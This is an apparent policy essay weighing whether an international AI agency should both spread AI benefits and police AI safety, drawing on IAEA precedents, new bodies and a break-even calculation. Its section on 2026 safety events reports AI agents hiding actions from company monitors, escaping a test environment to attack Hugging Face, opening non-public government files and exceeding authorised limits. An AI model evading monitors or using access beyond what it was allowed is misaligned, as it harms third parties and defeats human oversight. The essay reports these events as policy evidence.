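| Benefit | Motive it serves best | Risk it adds | Can the giver stop it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, such as a share of company profits or tax revenue | Growth | Little direct danger, though a recipient could spend it on risky AI | Future payments only |
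| Chips and data centres | Self-determination | The recipient can train or run dangerous systems | Only new deliveries, unless the chips contain controls |
| Computing time on the giver's machines | Growth, some self-determination | Misuse, which the owner may be able to detect | Yes, at once |
| Use of a model through an app or online service | Growth | Misuse and dependence on the provider | Yes, at once |
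| A model's weights | Self-determination | Anyone can remove the safety training | No |
| Technical training | Growth and self-determination | Some skills also help with dangerous work | No |
| Safety know-how, such as test methods and help for regulators | Cooperation on safety | Usually small, but some tests reveal how to cause harm | No |

The benefits that give a country the most independence are usually the hardest to take back. Online access is the easiest to make conditional, but it leaves a country dependent on the provider. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on what the United States might gain from sharing, makes a related distinction, which it admits is fuzzy, between sharing benefits and sharing power. It suggests offering money or monitored use of private models to states that join a coalition on safe development.

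Each kind of benefit also has practical problems. Sharing development resources could slow research at the frontier, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. Money lets recipients choose what they need, but it is hard to arrange and may do nothing for a country that wants to help build AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports long-term programmes to help poorer countries build and run their own computing infrastructure. It also notes the concern that getting states to agree on responsible use becomes harder when many more of them have large amounts of compute.

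Dennis and colleagues raise two other difficulties that a treaty designer should settle before anything else. First, markets may spread AI without any agency, and by early 2025 people in most countries could already use the leading chatbots. Second, powerful states may use benefits to push weaker ones into policies they would otherwise refuse. A condition that a safety body sees as an incentive can look like coercion to a country with no other supplier.

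*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety", and gives it three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues treat added risk as a cost to weigh against the gains from sharing, whereas Adan and colleagues make limiting that risk part of the task, so any single body that carried out their framework would have a mixed mandate from the start. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), two members of the Oxford group, had earlier pointed out in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China already influences who gets which benefits.

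### Bodies that exist or are starting up

As of late 2026, governments have set up several smaller bodies rather than an agency with the powers Belfield proposes. Two of these bodies already combine some promotion with some safety work.

The clearer case is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, the organization's objectives include widening access to AI technologies and services and promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support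 open-source software. The mandate combines promotion with safety, but the listed functions include no inspections, certificates or penalties.

None of the organisation's original 29 signatories belongs to the G7 or the European Union. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the organisation was still preparing to start full operations and would concentrate on practical partnerships and building capacity in the global South. *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that the organisation could shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. That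 is plausible for a body that harmonises standards, since the IAEA's non-binding codes influenced reactor rules.

The second mixed body is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department formed from its AI Safety Institute in June 2025. CAISI tests models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. The department also told it to defend American interests against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome. CAISI is part of a department that promotes American business, a position like that of Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima, but CAISI issues no licences.

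CAISI's predecessor was a founding member of the international network of AI institutes that Belfield hoped would grow into the agency he proposed. Governments agreed to form the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met that November. Its members test models and try to make their testing methods comparable. Britain and the United States had already agreed to carry out at least one joint test and to explore exchanging staff. The network has no authority over companies and does not distribute technology. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

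In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly agreed to set up two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who are to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and to report every year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss cooperation. Its first meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal with AI's benefits and dangers, but neither distributes the benefits or enforces safety rules. While the Dialogue was still a plan, Dennis and colleagues suggested that it could be the place to negotiate benefit-sharing.

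The table compares the proposals with the existing bodies. The column on powers shows which plans rely on other states to impose penalties.

| Proposal or body | What it shares | What it oversees | Powers | One body or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield: International AI Agency | Skills, computing infrastructure, public-good projects; approval to buy chips | Frontier training runs, companies, data centres | Sets standards, monitors, inspects; exporters withhold chips | One agency with both jobs, plus a chip treaty |
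| Nindler: enforcement agency | Its own assistance with AI | Safe AI research under a treaty | Drafts safety protocols; UN Security Council could authorise force in extreme cases | One |
| Trager and colleagues: International AI Organization | Certificates that keep markets open; monitoring services | National regulators | Certifies jurisdictions; other states impose trade barriers | One, with oversight its main job |
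| Ho and colleagues | Access to advanced systems; safety research | Compliance with standards for advanced AI | Sets standards, may monitor | Four |
| O'Keefe: "Chips for Peace" | AI's benefits in general | Frontier AI, through national rules | Members restrict inputs to outsiders | Commitments between states |
| Altman and colleagues | Nothing specified | Superintelligence projects | Inspects, audits, tests, restricts deployment | One, for oversight only |
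| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | Scientific results and income | Its own research; the compute limit for others | Sole right to develop the most advanced AI | One |
| Gomes | Subsidised chips with built-in checks | Large training runs and copies of capable models | Chips lose capability if they fail to report | One multilateral body with regional authorities |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Access to AI, partnerships, capacity building | Nothing so far; it promotes safe AI | Harmonises technical standards | One, with a mixed mandate |
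| CAISI | Testing, standards and support for American companies | Models that companies submit | Voluntary tests | One national body with mixed duties |
| Network of AI institutes | Test methods | Nothing directly; its members test models | None over companies | Several national bodies |
| UN panel and dialogue | Scientific assessments and a place to negotiate | Nothing | None | Two |

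## One agency or two for AI: running the tests

In September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway appealed for an international institution to oversee the most capable AI models, and 20 other leaders signed the appeal. They want UN members to explore a body that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model passes an agreed level of capability. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives this body no promotional work, although the leaders said that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

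UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Governments that act on these requests will have to decide whether the same body should also spread the technology, as Belfield proposes. They can use the four defences of a mixed mandate to decide, though the most relevant evidence about AI is only a few months old.

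### Who can evaluate a frontier model

Most people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, for the British and American government institutes, or for a few independent research groups. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) argues for a UN evaluation body and points out that no multilateral organisation has technical staff who could examine a developer's work.

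Evaluators need to think like attackers. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a way for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Helping states use AI takes different skills from checking that it is safe. A health ministry that wants an AI system for its clinics needs someone to choose a model, adapt it to local languages and records, and train the staff. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. Someone could teach one of these courses well without ever having checked whether a model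 conceals what it is doing. If one agency did both jobs and recorded how its experts spent their time, it would probably find little overlap.

Data centres are one exception. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards staff use. States give the IAEA itemised lists of the nuclear material at a site. Krawec's equivalent is a confidential list of a data centre's chips, servers, memory, network equipment and cooling systems. An engineer who helps a country build a data centre could also check its list. But Krawec thinks this tool has little chance in the near future, because it needs an agency with the power to demand the lists. She rates a public database of news, research papers, patents and chip shipments as far more feasible. The IAEA's analysts each spend between five minutes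 and an hour a day on their version of it, and the work does not require experience of assistance projects.

Training regulators is another exception. The signatories of the September appeal want every region to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", and evaluators are the best people to teach a regulator how to test models. This assistance is also safety work, like the IAEA's help to radiation regulators in the Model Project, so an agency with no promotional job could do it.

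The consultants of 1946 would object that an agency which only polices a technology soon falls behind it. The worry is more serious for AI than for reactors, because developers release new models every few months. But evaluators keep up by doing research on the newest models, and they would learn little about them by helping ministries adopt older ones. Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed a separate AI Safety Project for such research in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Developers and evaluators would work side by side only in a consortium such as MAGIC, which would build the models itself.

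The shortage of experts may also ease. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, suggests that AI auditors could do some of an inspectorate's work, though he thinks nobody yet knows which risks they could handle. An agency that relied on AI auditors would need access to models and a lot of computing power, and sharing staff with a promotional programme would provide neither.

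### Which members the benefits would bring in

An AI agency most needs the states whose companies train the most capable models, above all the United States and China, and the few states that control the supply of chips. Brundage points out that nine countries have nuclear weapons, but there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips, and one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print them.

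The Dutch prime minister signed the September appeal. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), even though it was not binding. China had by then launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries among its first members. China is the only known member whose companies compete at the frontier.

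China offered help, and many states far from the frontier joined, as the second defence of the mixed mandate predicts. Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan was a founding member in July, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, also signed the September appeal, which offered him no benefits. One signature on a non-binding text is weak evidence, but it suggests that some states will support oversight without getting benefits. They might still want something in return for letting inspectors in.

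Benefits are much less likely to influence the United States or China. China would value advanced chips, but the United States controls their export to keep them from China, so an agency could not offer them unless American policy changed. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, told investors that by the end of its 2026 financial year these controls had in effect shut it out of the Chinese market for data-centre chips. The United States already has the best chips and many of the best models. The most an agency could give it is reliable information about what other countries are doing, and a body that did only safety work could provide that.

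The nuclear precedents support the same conclusion. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control that followed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, because it seemed to lock in American dominance. They say the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager add in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that the IAEA has mostly monitored regional powers, and that the great powers have never accepted anything as intrusive. They found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. AI may be a harder case than explosives, because a cyber weapon loses much of its value once an inspector has seen it.

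Countries between these two groups might respond to benefits. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable model, and two weeks later restored it for about 100 American institutions. Accascina writes that European officials complained publicly about depending on decisions made in Washington. An offer of dependable access might persuade European or Gulf governments to accept inspections of their data centres. But the American government and a few companies control that access, so they could require inspections in return themselves, as nuclear suppliers did after 1974.

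The best argument for benefits is that they could make future inspections easier. Brundage thinks it may be feasible to keep track of the ten largest data centres, but much harder to track the top 100 or 1,000. If smaller data centres become capable of dangerous work, many more countries will need inspecting, and those the agency has helped for years may be more willing to let inspectors in. But the same help would also have spread the capabilities that made those inspections necessary.

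### What growing companies did about safety in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics portal, though a review found it had not reached sensitive personal data. Anthropic disclosed that its systems had entered those of other organisations after a configuration error gave them internet access. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that all this happened during testing, before the systems reached customers.

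OpenAI responded with measures that cost it time and money, which supports the third defence. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It said its new security standards had caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. In September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their enclosures, repaired the weaknesses they found, and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits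 in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Events in the same months also count against the defence. The September escape came after the August repairs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the second pause lasted 11 days. METR and Redwood had not verified that the company had fixed the faults they found in their own review. OpenAI's revenue also rose quickly. The Business Times reported in August that it was running at more than $40 billion a year, and in late September Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion. These figures are uncertain and may not measure quite the same thing, but there is no sign that customers left.

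This matters because the third defence relies on accidents hurting growth. OpenAI's agents harmed people who were not its customers, so the market gave the company little reason to be stricter. It may have acted because it feared a worse accident, new laws or the anger of its own staff. These are good reasons, but they do not show that an interest in selling AI produces safety. The industry is also divided. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

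Suppose an international agency had promised 40 countries access to the shelved model by October. Their governments would have complained about the delay, and the agency's promotional staff would have had to explain it. A private company can lose some sales over a delay, but the agency would be disappointing the members that vote on its budget.

Safer methods can also speed up the race. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. A promoter that pays for safety research may use the results to release more models.

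### What an agency's approval would be worth

The IAEA's defenders say that there is little to gain from capturing an agency without enforcement powers. There would be much more to gain from capturing several of the proposed AI agencies, because under Belfield's and Trager's plans the agency's approval would determine access to advanced chips or foreign markets.

In a hypothetical case, a country orders 50,000 chips at $40,000 each, so the agency's approval decides whether a $2 billion order goes ahead. A developer whose next model would earn $500 million a month also loses $2 billion if a strict finding delays it by four months. If either spent 3% of that sum to get a milder finding, the $60 million would be more than the IAEA's regular budget gives to safety and security in a year.

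Developers would still have reason to influence an agency that only gave advice. They already submit models to voluntary tests, and Accascina thinks this is partly because the tests give them a credential to cite. He presents this as a reason for them to cooperate with a UN evaluator, but it is also a reason for them to want lenient reports on their own models, particularly if the evaluator's other reports are strict enough for the public to trust.

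Some governments want approvals too, because they promote their own AI companies. The US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, announced in 2026 which institutions could use Anthropic's strongest model. A state that backs a leading AI company would want that company's models to pass, while a state without one would want access to models from elsewhere.

Brundage thinks the agency would have to be seen as "solely focused on ascertaining the facts". That is hard to reconcile with a promotional job. If the agency refused a state, the state would suspect a political motive, and if it approved a state in its own access programme, rivals would say it was protecting a customer.

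### When access is itself the hazard

A radiotherapy source can injure the people near it, but an AI model that is good at finding software flaws can help its user attack computers anywhere. Any decision to give a country such a model is therefore a safety decision, even if it looks like assistance.

Developers already treat access in this way. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected users reach advanced capabilities after identity checks, and the companies monitor those users and can cut them off. An agency that shared capable models would have to make the same judgments about governments, some of whose intelligence services would like to use the models for attacks. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a case for letting users reach advanced AI only through an interface the provider controls.

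The provider can then withdraw access, but it may have to cut off other users too. The June 2026 directive required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it turned both models off for everyone for 18 days. An agency would hesitate to turn off a model that hospitals in 40 countries relied on. If it had handed over the model's weights, it could not turn the model off at all.

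An AI agency might also have much less time to catch a violation than a nuclear one. Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran so that the country would need about a year to produce a weapon if it broke its promises. Brundage says that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds, although others may take months. An annual inspection of each recipient would be far too slow. OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff should then stop the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An international agency could not monitor every user this way, but it could audit the companies that do the monitoring, and it could refuse a state access before delivery, when refusal is still easy.

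### Critics who reject the nuclear model

Some critics think the IAEA is the wrong starting point. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that inspectors can police nuclear weapons because the weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is software that people copy and use everywhere. They also saw no hard evidence at the time that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and worried that such fears were distracting from harm to minorities and developing countries. They preferred staged releases and audits, like those of the US Food and Drug Administration, and an international body closer to the UN's climate panel or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

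Other writers Hatz reviews object that AI develops faster than institutions can respond and that private companies dominate it. They also note that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has created agreement about AI's dangers.

Defenders of the model mostly reply that inspectors should watch chips rather than software. Brundage thinks the chip supply is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one. Baker, whom Hatz cites, thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control if governments focus on hardware and prepare their methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Hardware controls may also do little to contain a model once a company has published its weights. The break-ins of 2026 fell far short of a catastrophe, but they weaken the claim that the dangers are hypothetical.

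Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that inspectors depend on governments to punish violations. The 2015 deal with Iran weakened after the United States withdrew in 2018, and Russia used its place on the Security Council to protect Syria when chemical weapons inspectors found violations. Brundage makes a similar point about Iran, where few people doubted the IAEA's main findings, but that did not prevent the bombing. Good inspectors can tell governments what is happening, but governments still have to agree on what to do.

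Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, criticised the September appeal for a different reason. He said that companies could carry on for years while governments negotiated a treaty, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Governments could do this while they negotiate, so his argument is more for acting now than against an agency. European and American law would also have limited force against a developer in a country that refused to cooperate.

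Most of these objections apply equally to safety agencies with and without a promotional job. Even the ITU, which Afina and Lewis offer as a better model, has a mixed mandate. It sets technical standards, and its development arm helps poorer countries build communication networks.

### Four structures and their first signs of failure

A single agency with both jobs in its treaty, as Belfield proposes, needs only one negotiation and one set of members. If a state failed a safety check, the director could refuse to help it without persuading another organisation. The agency would probably fail slowly. Members would notice the countries it had helped more readily than the accidents it had prevented, and money and good staff would move towards helping. The first sign would be that findings on states that receive benefits took longer to appear, or went through more drafts, than findings on other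 states. Outsiders could detect this if the agency recorded the date of every draft.

The second option is one agency with separate departments, separate budgets and published safety findings. The IAEA has done part of this, with separate departments under one Director General. An AI agency could go further by fixing the safety budget for several years, protecting the head of safety from dismissal by the director, and publishing every finding by a deadline. This arrangement keeps the shared membership and makes a softened finding easier to spot. It fails if members remove the protections one at a time, as IAEA members did with Amano's compulsory reviews in the summer of 2011. The first sign would be a finding withheld at a state's request, or a transfer of safety money to assistance that is described as temporary.

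Founders would need to write these protections into the treaty, because members find it very hard to separate the jobs later. Under the 1957 Euratom treaty, the Community must create conditions for the "speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries" and also deal with radiation protection and safeguards. In 2007 Germany, Ireland, Hungary, Austria and Sweden declared that the treaty needed updating and supported a conference to revise it, but any change requires every member state to agree. Environmental groups such as Greenpeace have wanted the IAEA to give up promotion, but that would mean amending the Statute, which takes a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and acceptance by two-thirds of the members. In 1999 the conference approved an amendment that would only enlarge the Board, and by 2025 too few members had accepted it for it to take effect.

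Governments could instead create two agencies and require the one that distributes benefits to deal only with states that hold a current certificate from the safety agency. This would keep the leverage of the IAEA's Conditions for Assistance, but the agency distributing benefits could no longer relax the condition on its own. Ho and colleagues' separate bodies for access and standards could work this way. But everyone who wants the benefits would press the safety agency to grant certificates. A state that failed to get one might also go to another supplier, and China's organisation already offers training without inspecting anyone. The rule would therefore work only if all the main suppliers respected it. Early signs of failure would be provisional certificates, waivers, and approvals that arrive shortly before a large delivery.

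A body that handles only safety is closest to what the leaders asked for in September. It would have no programme of its own to protect, and it could start with the staff and methods of the existing national institutes. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that such a body can attract nearly every state if governments use their trade rules as an incentive to join. Without those rules, an AI safety body may look like a club of advanced countries protecting their lead, a criticism that developing countries have also made of the nuclear system.

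Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer an AI body like the IAEA inside the UN but has left the form open so that nobody rejects the idea over its form, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre would also like the G7 and G20 to take up the subject, because they are more focused. A G7 body would be easier to start but harder for other countries to trust. It would be failing if its membership never grew beyond the states that already had testing institutes, or if poorer members joined but never sent a report.

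### A break-even calculation

A designer can compare one agency with two by estimating what each would gain and lose. Let *S* be the money that one agency saves each year by sharing offices and staff. Let *M* be the yearly value, in harm avoided, of members that join only because the agency combines both jobs. Suppose the agency makes *n* serious safety findings a year, combining the jobs raises the chance of softening each one by *q*, and a softened finding causes average harm *H*. One agency is better if

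*S* + *M* > *n* × *q* × *H*

and the break-even value of *q* is (*S* + *M*) / (*n* × *H*).

All the numbers here are invented. Compared with two agencies, one saves $20 million a year and attracts ten extra states, each worth $3 million a year in harm avoided, so its advantages come to $50 million a year. It makes five serious findings a year, and softening one causes $500 million of harm on average. The two options break even if promotion makes the agency soften an extra 2% of its serious findings (50 / (5 × 500)). At 1%, one agency is better by $25 million a year, while at 4%, two agencies are better by $50 million a year.

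| Case | *S* + *M*, $ million | *H*, $ million | Break-even *q* | Better choice if *q* is 1% | Better choice if *q* is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 50 | 500 | 2% | One agency | Two agencies |
| The ten states host large data centres and are worth $15 million each | 170 | 500 | 6.8% | One agency | One agency |
| As above, but a softened finding does ten times the harm | 170 | 5,000 | 0.7% | Two agencies | Two agencies |
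| Starting numbers, but two agencies with a certificate rule would attract the same ten states | 20 | 500 | 0.8% | Two agencies | Two agencies |

Defenders of a single agency most often overlook the last case. If the certificate rule brings in the same members, the single agency's only advantage is lower running costs, and a very small bias is enough to cancel it.

The case with ten times the harm is too simple, because if a softened finding can do that much damage, bringing the states concerned under any kind of oversight is also worth much more. If bringing in each of the ten is worth $150 million a year instead of $15 million, the advantages rise to $1,520 million and the break-even value returns to about 6%. The result therefore depends on whether promotional benefits bring in the states where the worst harm could start. The United States and China have not joined the same agency or the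 same appeal, and an agency has little to offer either of them, so for the most dangerous models *M* may be close to zero while *H* is at its largest.

*q* could also be negative. Staff who help a country for years may get access that a visiting inspector never does, and so find faults that a separate safety agency would miss. The Japanese review of 2007 doesn't settle this, because nobody has shown that promotion caused the review's error.

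An agency could estimate *q* by asking outsiders to compare the first drafts of its findings with the published versions, separately for states that do and do not receive benefits. It could also give two panels of evaluators the same file on a faulty model and tell only one panel that the agency has promised the country access. The difference between their reports would measure the pressure from the promise itself, but not from a director who wants it kept.
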